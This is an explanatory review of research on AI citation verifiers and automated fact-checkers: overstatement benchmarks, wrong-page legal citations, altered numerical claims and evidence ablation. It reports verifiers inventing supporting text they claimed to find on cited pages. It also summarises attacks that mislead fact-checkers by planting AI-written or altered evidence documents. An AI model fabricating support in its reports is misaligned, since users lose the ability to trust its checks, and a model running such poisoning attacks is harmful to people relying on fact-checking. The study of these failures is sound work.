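Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 draft pairs. They accepted a pair only if the passage supported the weaker claim but not the stronger one and the two claims differed mainly in one respect. Cohen's kappa for their initial decisions was 0.78. After resolving disagreements, the team accepted 283 pairs and used 198 for its main results, with 39 or 40 of each kind.

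### The monotonicity test

A good verifier should give the supported claim a higher score than the stronger one. If *e* is the cited passage, the test is:

> score(*e*, safe) > score(*e*, raised)

Here "safe" is the supported claim and "raised" is the stronger one. A pair that fails the test is a monotonicity violation. Wang and colleagues report two measures:

> monotonicity violation rate = (pairs with score(*e*, raised) ≥ score(*e*, safe)) ÷ (all pairs)

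> force sensitivity = sum of [score(*e*, safe) − score(*e*, raised)] ÷ (all pairs)

A low violation rate and a high force sensitivity are better. In the ordinary prompt, judges choose among five labels. "Fully supported" scores 1, "partially supported" scores 0.5, and "unsupported", "contradicted" and "irrelevant" score 0.

Suppose an invented passage reads "In a 2022 survey of about 400 nurses, those who drank coffee at night tended to sleep worse." A judge might score four pairs as follows:

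| Safe claim | Raised claim | Safe score | Raised score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses who drank coffee at night tended to sleep worse | Coffee at night made nurses sleep worse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Among the nurses surveyed, coffee at night went with worse sleep | Among shift workers, coffee at night goes with worse sleep | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The survey covered about 400 nurses | The survey covered exactly 400 nurses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
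| In 2022, nurses who drank coffee at night tended to sleep worse | Nurses who drink coffee at night now tend to sleep worse | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The third pair is a tie and the fourth is a reversal. Both count equally as violations, so the violation rate is 2/4, or 50%. Force sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0 − 0.5)/4 = 0.25.

### Asking about strength

The four judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. They assessed each claim in a separate request, so they never compared the two versions directly. With 198 pairs and four judges, each prompt produced 792 results.

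With the ordinary prompt, which was to check whether the cited passage supported the claim, 47.2% of the results were violations. Violations fell to 24.5% with a prompt that named the five kinds of overstatement and was to check whether the claim went beyond what the passage justified.

Wang and colleagues used two control prompts to find out why. One asked about the strength of the claim without naming the five kinds of overstatement. The violation rate was again 24.5%, so the improvement doesn't depend on telling judges which kinds to look for.

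The other control kept the labels and answer format of the strength prompts but told judges to focus on irrelevant qualities, such as fluency and citation placement. Violations rose to 50.9%, so the new labels and format alone can't explain the improvement. The control is imperfect because the irrelevant instructions may have distracted the judges.

Both strength prompts reduced violations for all four judges. With the ordinary prompt, the judges had the fewest violations on changes of relation, which often replace an obvious phrase such as "associated with". Changes of certainty, time and number were harder.

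The team dropped 52 surplus relation pairs to balance the five kinds of pairs, and keeping them would probably have lowered the overall rate. The rates also don't show how often overstatements occur in ordinary AI answers, because the team chose passages with a clear limit that a claim could exceed.

### Ties and reversals

The paper doesn't separate ties from reversals, but for three of the prompts they can be calculated from its other figures. Under these prompts a claim scores either 1 or 0, so a correctly ordered pair adds 1 to the total difference, a tie adds 0 and a reversal subtracts 1. For the prompt that names the five kinds, 598 results were in the correct order. A force sensitivity of 0.754 implies a total of 597, so there was one reversal.

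| Prompt | Violations | Ties | Reversals | Force sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support | 374 | Unknown | Unknown | 0.333 |
| Strength, five kinds named | 194 | 193 | 1 | 0.754 |
| Strength, no kinds named | 194 | 192 | 2 | 0.753 |
| Irrelevant qualities | 403 | 394 | 9 | 0.480 |

The judges almost never preferred the overstatement under these prompts. When they failed, they usually gave both claims the same score. The ties also include any pair for which a judge refused to answer or gave an unreadable reply.

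The 24.5% figure is an upper limit on the false acceptance rate, because accepting the stronger claim always produces a violation when the only scores are 0 and 1. A tie can mean that the judge accepted both claims or rejected both, so some of the 193 ties may be false rejections of the supported claim.

The ordinary prompt has three possible scores, so the number of reversals can't be calculated from its figures. If there were none, the judges lowered the score by a full point in about 110 results, by half a point in about 308, and not at all in 374. On that assumption, they noticed a difference in just over half of the results but usually treated it as a minor fault.

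Force sensitivity can't be compared between prompts with different scales. The prompt about irrelevant qualities has higher force sensitivity than the ordinary prompt (0.480 against 0.333) despite more violations, because every correctly ordered pair counts as a full point with that prompt.

### Why word overlap has fewer violations

A simple measure of word overlap had a violation rate of 32.8%, well below the judges' 47.2% with the ordinary prompt, partly because overlap scores can take many values and so produce fewer exact ties. A scorer that picked random numbers from a continuous range would have a violation rate of about 50%. One that flipped a coin between 0 and 1 would have a rate of 75%, because half of its pairs would be ties, which count as violations.

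The differences between overlap scores are also small, averaging 0.066, compared with 0.333 for the judges. Such small differences make it hard to set one cut-off for accepting claims that works for every passage.

The Ebola example shows how word overlap can rank claims correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose the score is the share of a claim's words that occur in the passage, which reads "Ebola's R0 typically sits around 1.5 to 2.0." Repeating that sentence scores 8/8. The overstatement "Ebola's R0 is 2.0" scores lower, at 3/4, but only because "is" does not occur in the passage. A faithful paraphrase, "Ebola's reproduction number usually lies between 1.5 and 2.0", scores 3/9, which ranks it below the overstatement.

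Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that lowers the overlap score when a claim drops a visible limit, for example by changing "may" to "will". Its violation rate was 23.2%, slightly below the judges' best result. But they designed the rule around the same five kinds of change, and it still failed on 35.0% of the number pairs and 43.6% of the time pairs.

### When leniency is an error

Under Rashkin and colleagues' definition, a judge errs when it marks an overstatement as fully supported. How much the error matters depends on the claim and its use. Few readers would be misled if "about 400 nurses" became "exactly 400 nurses", but changing an association into a cause could affect a medical decision.

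The annotators rated 32 of the 198 overstatements as subtle, 155 as clear, and 11 as serious or strongly misleading. Even if all four judges failed on every subtle pair, those pairs would account for only 128 of the 374 violations under the ordinary prompt. The violation rate for the other pairs is therefore at least 37%, so trivial differences don't explain most of the result. With the strength prompts, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 10%.

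Some kinds of change may have been harder partly because they were more often subtle. The annotators rated 16 of the 40 number pairs and 10 of the 39 time pairs as subtle, but none of the relation pairs.

Common definitions of partial support also don't fit overstatement well. Thakur and colleagues told their judge to use this label when the citation supports some parts of a sentence but "other parts are missing". If a claim changes "may have been" to "were", every part of it has a counterpart in the source and only the certainty differs, so the right label may be unclear.

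The user's question can also supply a limit that the answer omits. If someone asks about seizures in children, "patients" in the answer probably means children. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which evaluates citations to clinical guidelines, therefore tells its judge not to fault a claim for omitting a limit already in the question.

Judges can be too strict as well. *Peerify* (2026) examined 150 errors that verifiers made on claims known to be supported. In some, the verifier found the right passage and understood the claim, but marked it as only partially supported because the passage did not repeat one detail word for word.

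### How instructions set the standard

Instructions can change a judge's strictness much more than they did in ForceBench. In *One note in three* (2026), one model reviewed about 1,300 suspected errors in clinical notes written by AI. It confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions and 79.0% when told to include minor or arguable errors. All 902 decisions that changed went from unconfirmed to confirmed.

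The choice of verifier has a similar effect on measured citation quality. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a lenient verifier marked about 3% of the citations in AI-written texts as unsupported, while strict verifiers marked 14% to 18% in the same texts. Much of this difference came from the strict verifiers rejecting supported claims. On test cases with known answers, they recognised only a quarter of the supported claims.

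A stricter prompt can raise a judge's threshold for reporting a difference without making it better at telling claims apart. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to compare pairs of answers. Stricter instructions about when to declare a tie stopped one model from choosing a winner between equally good answers, but also made it miss some small, real differences.

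The same could be true of ForceBench. Suppose a judge rates the supported claim at 0.9 and the overstatement at 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.6 it accepts both, which is a violation, but with a cut-off of 0.8 it accepts only the supported claim. The strength prompts may have raised the cut-off to a point between the two ratings. Raising it above both would not have helped, because rejecting both claims is also a violation.

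Small changes in the wording of a judge's instructions can alter its verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most when judges had to rate a text from 1 to 5. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found that judgments of whether an answer follows from its evidence were steadier than most, with an average kappa of 0.69 across five wordings. Wang and colleagues tested only one ordinary wording and ran it once, so another wording could have given a rate somewhat different from 47.2%.

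### Missing words of certainty

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested small overstatements, but added harmless edits, such as new formatting or word order, as a control. Three people independently decided whether each edit made a claim go beyond its evidence. Seven AI judges, most of them small models, then graded the claims. The researchers converted each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off that left at least 90% of its verdicts unchanged after harmless edits.

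Although the judges were asked specifically about overstatements, on average they changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of them, compared with 5.5% of the harmless edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56.1% of the overstatements. These results don't conflict with ForceBench's, because the judges here were mostly weaker.

The judges noticed 38.3% of the edits that broadened a claim's scope but only 26.2% of those that made it more certain or removed its conditions. They did worst when an edit removed a hedge such as "may", noticing 21.0% of these changes. This matters because words such as "will", "guaranteed" and "completely" were more common in claims that were more overstated, according to *RIGOURATE* (2026), which measures exaggeration in scientific writing.

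Models may also accept broad scientific statements too readily. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models gave higher ratings than both laypeople and experts did to scientific conclusions and to generic statements, which describe a group without saying how many of its members they cover. That could make an AI judge less likely to flag a claim that omits a study's limits, though the experiment did not test citation checking.

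Chen and colleagues overstate a claim in their own abstract. It reports that asking a model to be accurate has opposite effects on the scope and the certainty of its claims, but in the body of the paper this is only a prediction, and the section on it reads "Not measured here."

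## Legal citations that point to the right case and the wrong page

American lawyers often cite the exact page that supports a claim, so a verifier may have only one page to read. That makes these citations a good test of whether the verifier compares a claim with its source or only recognises the subject.

### How a legal citation works

One court opinion states that courts must reconcile a jury's answers where they fairly can, and cites *Technical Resource Services v. Dornier*, 134 F.3d 1458, 1464 (11th Cir. 1998). Lawyers call such a claim a proposition. The case starts on page 1458 of volume 134 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided it in 1998. Page 1464 is the pinpoint page, where a reader should find support for the proposition.

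A database lookup can confirm that a case exists and that its name matches the volume and page. That check would have caught the fake citations in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), where two New York lawyers filed a brief citing opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Two weeks after the lawyers first cited the cases, opposing counsel questioned whether the cases existed. The sanctions order required the lawyers to write to each judge they had falsely named as the author of one of six fake opinions.

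A lookup would not catch a citation to page 1467 of *Dornier* instead of page 1464, because the case is real and has a page 1467.

### Wrong cases and wrong pages

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Verma (2026) altered real citations from US court opinions and from briefs, the written arguments lawyers submit to courts. Some alterations replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, while others changed only the pinpoint page. Thirteen models, one of them in two settings, then judged whether the cited text supported the claim.

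The fourteen configurations caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Even with high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions and 18% in briefs. Verma suggests that claims in briefs may be narrower, making a wrong page easier to notice, but did not test this.

The table gives both error rates for six of the configurations on court opinions, first with the ordinary prompt and then with a stricter one.

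| Model | Wrong pages accepted | Valid citations rejected | Wrong pages accepted, strict prompt | Valid citations rejected, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5% | 4.1% | 48.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5% | 15.6% | 33.7% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 11.0% | 32.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 11.9% | 22.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 40.2% | 13.1% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
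| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.9% | 22.5% | 49.3% |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages with the ordinary prompt, but it also rejected more than a third of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient of the fourteen but one of the stricter judges in the benchmark by Leung and colleagues, so a judge's strictness in one test may not carry over to another.

### Why models accept the wrong page

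According to Verma, models accept a citation when the page shares a topic with the claim. Page 1467 of *Dornier* concerns a company's business reasons in an antitrust dispute. It mentions the jury's verdict but not the duty to reconcile a jury's answers. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway and wrote that the page "expressly holds" that the court must adopt a consistent view. For about two thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5's explanation described supporting text that was not there. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have little reason to doubt it.

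The models may also have drawn on training data about the case. The *Dornier* opinion supports the claim on a different page, so a model trained on the opinion could accept the citation regardless of what the cited page contains. For *SEC v. Chenery*, a well-known Supreme Court case, GPT-5 reported an exact phrase on a page that does not contain it. The phrase could have come from the citing paragraph or from the model's training.

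Another of Verma's experiments suggests that a shared topic is not the whole explanation. Verma replaced some cited cases with others that the original case had criticised or had distinguished (explained why they did not apply). These replacements are closely related in subject, yet the models caught between 68% and 100% of them. Every model did better on them than on wrong pages in court opinions, although Verma writes that such replacements "may be even harder" to detect. The samples were small, with at most 37 altered citations of each kind.

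A test using opinions published after the models' training would help separate the two explanations, because the models could not remember those cases.

### A changed pointer and an unchanged claim

This experiment changes only the page cited, so the sentence about jury answers is as true as before and does not count as an altered claim.

The verifier still has to decide whether a passage on a related subject supports the claim. The task would be the same if someone had kept page 1464 and rewritten the sentence to say that courts have no duty to reconcile a jury's answers.

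The two tests may differ in difficulty. An altered claim usually has a close counterpart in its source, such as 1783 where the claim has 1785, and the verifier has to notice the difference. A wrong page often contains nothing like the claim, which should make the mismatch easier to see. But a model's memory of the case makes it more likely to accept a wrong page and may help it reject a false claim. The miss rates for wrong pages therefore can't be used to estimate those for altered claims.

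Verma first asked a model to change each passage slightly and leave the citation alone. Human reviewers found that the model often changed words unrelated to the cited proposition, so Verma abandoned this method.

### Whether the wrong page supports the claim after all

A nearby page may also support the claim, because a discussion can run over a page break or a court can state a rule in its introduction and repeat it later. A model that accepts such a page is right, but the test counts its answer as a miss. Verma acknowledges that this could make the models look worse than they are.

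To check the labels, three legal analysts with litigation experience each assessed 23 citations from each collection. Their verdicts matched the expected labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. Verma describes these figures as agreement that the altered citations lack support, but the samples also included unaltered citations and citations to the wrong case. Only seven of the ten opinion citations that all three analysts assessed had a wrong page, so this check is weak evidence about wrong pages in particular.

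A rough calculation shows how much mislabelling could matter. If 12% of the pages labelled wrong in court opinions did support their claims, and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning accepted all of them, its miss rate on the remaining pages would be about 32% instead of 40%. If the same were true of 16% of the pages labelled wrong in briefs, its miss rate there would fall from 18% to under 3%. The result for court opinions is therefore much more secure than the result for briefs, which also comes from a small sample of at most 145 citations that give a page.

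Quotations provide better evidence that most of the misses are real. Most of the wrong-page examples quote the cited case word for word. When GPT-5 accepted one of these examples, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time. A text search could flag many of these errors without an AI judge, although lawyers' brackets and ellipses would complicate the matching.

### The cost of a stricter prompt

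Verma then wrote a stricter prompt, telling models to check that any quoted words appeared on the page and that the page itself, rather than the case in general, supported the claim. Models were also not to say that a page "expressly states" something unless they could find the words or a close paraphrase.

Every configuration caught more wrong pages with this prompt. The gains ranged from 10 to 28 percentage points on court opinions and from 7 to 36 on briefs. GPT-5 improved by 14.1 points on claims with quotations and by 10.5 on claims without them, so the prompt did more than make it search for matching words.

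The models also rejected more valid citations, by 1 to 25 points. Verma concludes that the prompt made them "more skeptical overall, not more selective". That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false rejection rate on court opinions tripled. But in the other thirteen configurations, detection on those opinions rose more than false rejections did. Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate for wrong pages rose 15 points while its false rejection rate rose only one point, which is hard to explain by a general increase in skepticism.

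### Five errors from court filings

*Who Checks the Citations?*, from a team at Princeton, covers a wider range of legal errors. The team based its taxonomy on real court filings, including one that quoted words that don't appear in the Supreme Court decision it cited. To build its benchmark, the team took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, planted errors in half, and added 300 statements by language models about what cases decided.

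An AI agent searched CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and the web for up to 30 steps per excerpt. The table shows the share of each kind of error that GPT-5 caught in the study's first version (May 2026) and in the October revision.

| Error | What a checker needs | May | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Database lookup | 100% | 100% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | Database lookup | 97.1% | 100% |
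| The page is wrong | Text with page numbers | 18.2% | 52.8% |
| The quotation is inexact | Text of the opinion | 82.6% | 95.2% |
| The claim misstates the case | Text of the opinion | 84.0% | 83.2% |

The last row is closest to an altered claim, but the result may not apply to small changes. About 60% of the misstatements in the full benchmark came from models describing what a case decided from only its reference and year. Many of these descriptions were probably entirely wrong, and such errors are easier to detect than a missing qualifier.

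People also cite the wrong page. While reviewing GPT-5's apparent false alarms, the team found mistakes in the original briefs, including one that cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision instead of page 68.

### What the scores mean for a court clerk

In the May version, GPT-5 had a recall of 82.8%, the share of planted errors that it found, and an F1 of 60.5%. The team computed both scores on the same flagged passages, so together they imply the precision, which is the share of flags that were correct:

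> precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1)

> precision = 0.605 × 0.828 ÷ (1.656 − 0.605) = 0.48

This agrees with the published precision of 47.6%. Slightly more than half of the agent's flags would therefore be false alarms. Each flag would be a reason for a clerk to look up the citation, but not enough to accuse a lawyer of an error. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer than in the benchmark.

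The October version of *Who Checks the Citations?* reports a slightly higher recall for GPT-5, 84.4%, but a precision of only 40.8%. It also adds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%. At these rates, in a set of briefs with 100 errors, GPT-5 would find about 84 and raise about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would find about 63 and raise about 20. The better choice depends on whether missed errors or clerks' time spent checking false alarms would hurt the court more.

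Checking is also slow. GPT-5 averaged 16.9 steps per excerpt in the May version and 15.3 in October, and excerpts averaged about 3.5 citations. The longest brief the team collected had more than 1,000 citations, which would take over 4,000 steps at the October rate. GPT-5 wasted some steps repeating searches that had already failed. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, and running out of steps caused more than a third of the misses the team analysed.

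### Page numbers behind a paywall

US court opinions are in the public domain, but the standard page numbers come from commercial publishers, and free copies often lack them. Subscription services such as Westlaw and LexisNexis have the numbers, but a search on a commercial service can cost up to $100. In one test, GPT-5 found both quotations from a Supreme Court case in a free copy without page markers, but it had not confirmed the page after 28 steps.

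In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson attribute GPT-5's 18.2% detection rate for wrong pages to this lack of access, not to the model's ability. Their later results suggest that access is only part of the problem. In the October version, GPT-5 caught 52.8% of wrong pages, still without a subscription database. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. If the rate was the same for wrong-page citations, these gaps could explain fewer than half of GPT-5's remaining misses. The models in Verma's experiment had the text of the cited page and still accepted many wrong pages.

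Gaps in free databases also cause false alarms. The Princeton test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%. Claude Code often avoided false alarms by searching for the opinion's content instead of its reference number.

People who represent themselves in court face the same barrier because they rarely have subscriptions. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal has noted that "a simple search on CanLII" is enough to check whether a case exists. But CanLII did not allow AI agents to search the database when the Princeton team wrote about it.

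## Automated fact-checkers given altered claims

A citation judge is given a claim and its source, but an automated fact-checker is usually given only the claim and has to find the evidence. Researchers began testing fact-checkers with altered claims years before AI search tools made citation judges common. Their tests show that a model can get many verdicts right without comparing the claim with the evidence.

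### From claim to verdict

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) divides automated fact-checking into four steps. The system picks a claim worth checking, retrieves evidence, chooses a verdict, and sometimes writes a justification. The verdict is usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For a citation, both "refuted" and "not enough information" mean that the source does not support the claim.

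Many of these systems were trained on FEVER, a collection of 185,445 short claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. Annotators wrote simple claims based on the introductions of popular articles, then changed them in six ways. The table shows their examples for the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK". In the last column, the original claim is the only source.

| Change | New claim | Does the source support it? |
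|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | Yes |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before | No, it contradicts the claim |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France | No |
| Substitute something different | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | No |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London | No |
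| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU | Yes, if the reader knows that the UK was then a member |

FEVER's own labels can differ from the last column, because annotators could use any Wikipedia page as evidence. For example, another page could support the claim about France. The guidelines are also strict about what counts as "refuted". A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can have two citizenships.

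FEVER's guidelines barred cautious wording such as "might be" from the claims, so the dataset is a poor test of whether a checker detects a missing "may". AI judges missed this kind of change most often in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

The team's first system retrieved the five pages most similar to a claim, picked five sentences from them, and passed these to an entailment model. It chose the right label for 50.9% of the test claims, but for only 31.9% when it also had to find the right evidence. Given the correct sentences, the same kind of model labelled about 81% of a separate set of claims correctly. Results with the evidence supplied are the most relevant to citation checking, because a citation already names the source.

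### Early tests

Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, applied simple rewriting rules to FEVER claims and kept the evidence unchanged. One claim was that Philip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*, but according to the evidence, Peter Yates directed it and D'Antoni produced it. Some rules reworded claims like this one without changing their meaning, and others negated them. The accuracy of six complete systems fell by 11 to 29 percentage points.

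Two entailment models lost about 20 points even when given the correct evidence, so poor retrieval doesn't explain the drop. For one of them, accuracy fell from about 89% to 77% on altered claims that kept the original meaning, 57% on simple negations and 49% on negations with other rewording. Thorne and Vlachos suggest that the models relied on words shared by the claim and the evidence, which a negation barely changes.

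Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a model on FEVER claims without showing it any evidence, and it still labeled 61.7% of claims correctly. Always giving the same label would have scored 33.3%. The model could often infer the label from habits in how annotators worded the claims. In the training data, for instance, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims.

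For each pair it tested, the team then wrote a second pair that changed the same fact in both the claim and the evidence. One original pair had the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and evidence that he is English. In the new pair, both the claim and the evidence described him as American. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, two supported and two refuted. A model that looks only at the claim must give the same verdict whichever evidence it is paired with, so it gets exactly half of the pairs right. A leading system that had scored 81.8% on ordinary FEVER pairs scored 58.7% on the new ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

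### VitaminC

For *Get Your Vitamin C!* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021), annotators read about 305,000 revised sentences from Wikipedia's edit history and identified 107,056 in which a fact had changed. For each one, they tried to write one claim that only the old version supported and another that only the new version supported. One edit raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the claim that Prius sales exceeded 5 million is false according to the old sentence and true according to the new one.

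A model also can't judge both versions in these contrastive pairs correctly from memory alone, even if it remembers the true sales figure. Including synthetic pairs, the collection has more than 400,000 claim-evidence pairs.

A model trained on FEVER was highly accurate on ordinary FEVER claims, but it changed its verdict in only 56% of contrastive cases, where the evidence called for a change. Adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86% and lowered its FEVER accuracy by less than one point.

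### Changing the claim or the evidence

Some researchers alter the evidence to mislead a fact-checker. *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022) tested two ways of doing this. Adding AI-written documents to the collection that the checkers searched reduced one system's accuracy on refuted and undecided claims from 73% to 29%. Altering existing documents, an attack called AdvMod, also reduced accuracy sharply. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) tested both hiding relevant evidence and planting false evidence. Planted evidence could mislead a checker even when the original evidence was still there.

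A fact-checker misled by a forged document may still have compared it with the claim correctly, because the fault is in the document. When the claim has been altered instead, the source is still sound, and reading it carefully is enough to expose the error. So only experiments that change the claim and keep the evidence fixed reproduce the case of an altered claim with a valid source.

The same edit can be an altered claim or tampered evidence, depending on what the checker uses as evidence. If someone changes 1783 to 1785 in a footnoted Wikipedia sentence, a reader who compares the sentence with the cited book is checking an altered claim, while a fact-checker that uses the sentence to judge other claims is relying on tampered evidence.

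In a survey, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues counted 53 published methods of attacking fact-checkers: 38 target claims, 13 target evidence and 2 create new pairs of both. They found defences against only 13 of the 53. Many of the claim attacks keep the original meaning, for example by adding typing errors or using casual language, so they test whether a checker still recognises the same fact rather than whether it notices a false one. Researchers had no common benchmark, so the survey can't provide an overall failure rate for altered claims.

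### Changed numbers

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) altered real claims containing numbers from QuanTemp, a fact-checking dataset, and kept the evidence fixed. They gave models the correct evidence with the fact-checkers' verdict summaries removed. In one example, the evidence gave the US unemployment rate in February 2020 as 3.5%, but an untuned model accepted an altered claim that it was "six percent".

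The test set had 264 true claims and 615 false ones. Altering the true claims produced 1,029 false versions of six kinds. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model family. The table includes three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3: one without further training, one trained only on original claims, and one trained on both original and altered claims. The first row gives the share of true claims each model accepted, and the other rows give the share of altered claims it rejected.

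| Claims | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3, untuned | Qwen3, original claims | Qwen3, original and altered claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered true claims | 78.1% | 74.7% | 86.4% | 95.8% | 93.2% |
| New value in words ("3.5%" to "thirty-five percent") | 86.1% | 86.1% | 69.6% | 7.4% | 96.3% |
| New approximate value ("50 years" to "about 5 years") | 92.7% | 92.0% | 85.1% | 8.6% | 95.7% |
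| Wrong range ("30 million" to "10–15 million") | 93.4% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 9.5% | 95.8% |
| Random value ("12 points" to "47 points") | 90.1% | 92.1% | 87.0% | 12.5% | 99.5% |
| Minus sign ("5%" to "-5%") | 39.2% | 53.9% | 27.3% | 7.7% | 98.1% |
| Number masked ("3.5%" to "####") | 17.0% | 19.6% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 100% |
| All altered claims | 74.0% | 73.9% | 62.8% | 8.7% | 97.7% |

A model trained only on original claims did very well on unaltered true claims but accepted 91% of their altered versions. Aarnes and Setty conclude that this training taught it to confirm the form of a claim without checking the claim against the evidence. The model may have learned to recognise the kinds of claim and evidence that usually go with a "true" label, because its training included no true claims with only the number changed. It rejected 97% of the altered versions of false claims, so an average over both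 groups would partly hide the failure.

Adding altered claims to the training, a method called adversarial fine-tuning, restored the rejection rate to 97.7% but lowered the acceptance of true claims by 2.6 points. Even a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters reached 88.4% after this training.

The totals overstate the tuned model's advantage over GPT-5.4 Pro. A masked claim, such as one about a "rate of ####", has no number to compare with the evidence, and any reader would see that it is damaged. The tuned models could learn the convention of labelling such claims false, while the others had to guess it. Without the masked claims and the small group with minus signs, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini both rejected about 90% of altered claims, compared with about 97% for the tuned model.

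Some of the labels are also doubtful. The published example of a wrong range changes "over 30 million filed" to "over 10–15 million filed". If over 30 million people filed, then over 15 million did too, so the evidence arguably still supports the weaker claim. Similarly, under FEVER's guidelines, evidence that a person won five Academy Awards supports the claim that they won three.

GPT-5.4 Pro also rejected about 22% of the unaltered true claims. If it would have rejected those claims whatever number they contained, it caught roughly 87% of the alterations to the claims it accepted. That is still a fairly good result, but the models received the correct evidence, and Aarnes and Setty ran each test only once.

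### Training on one kind of change

The tuned model did not always recognise types of change missing from its training. Leaving masked numbers out of training cut its rejection rate for them to 13%, and leaving out values written in words cut the rate for those to 62%. Leaving out approximate, random or range changes had little effect.

The tuned model's advantage over the untuned model was larger for small changes than for very large ones. Aarnes and Setty argue from this that the tuned model compares quantities instead of recognising signs of editing. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that only recognises signs of editing would also gain most on small changes if the untuned model already catches most large ones.

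They then tested the model on 5,227 numerical pairs from VitaminC, where the claim stays the same and the number in the evidence changes. The untuned model judged both members of a pair correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the adversarially tuned model. After tuning, the model accepted 31.5% of the claims that the evidence refuted, up from 8.4%. For example, the tuned model treated evidence of "$24.9 million" as support for "grossed more than $25 million".

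The wording of VitaminC's claims is a likelier explanation for the model's weakness than Aarnes and Setty's view that resistance to changed claims and resistance to changed evidence are separate skills. The model's input is one claim and one piece of evidence, with nothing to show which was edited. Many VitaminC claims state limits such as "more than", but the model had learned to check whether two numbers were close. A model trained on both datasets scored about 98% on each, so the weakness is fixable, but success on one kind of altered number doesn't guarantee success on another.

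### Taking the evidence away

Another way to test whether a model uses its evidence is to remove that evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) call their version Fact-Ablated Evaluation in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. A model reads a document, gives a verdict on a claim, and names the sentences that justify it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, repeating this four times. Once no evidence is left, the verdict should become "not enough information".

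Their first measure, immediate sensitivity, compares accuracy before any deletion (*a*₀) with accuracy after the first deletion (*a*₁), using the original labels both times:

> immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁ ÷ *a*₀

A high value is good, because a model should stop giving the original verdict when its evidence is deleted. The accuracies after deletion in this table are calculated from the published scores for FEVER claims.

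| Model | All evidence | After one deletion | After four deletions | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% | 75.2% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% | 10.8% |
| Llama, trained with evidence removed | 95.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% |

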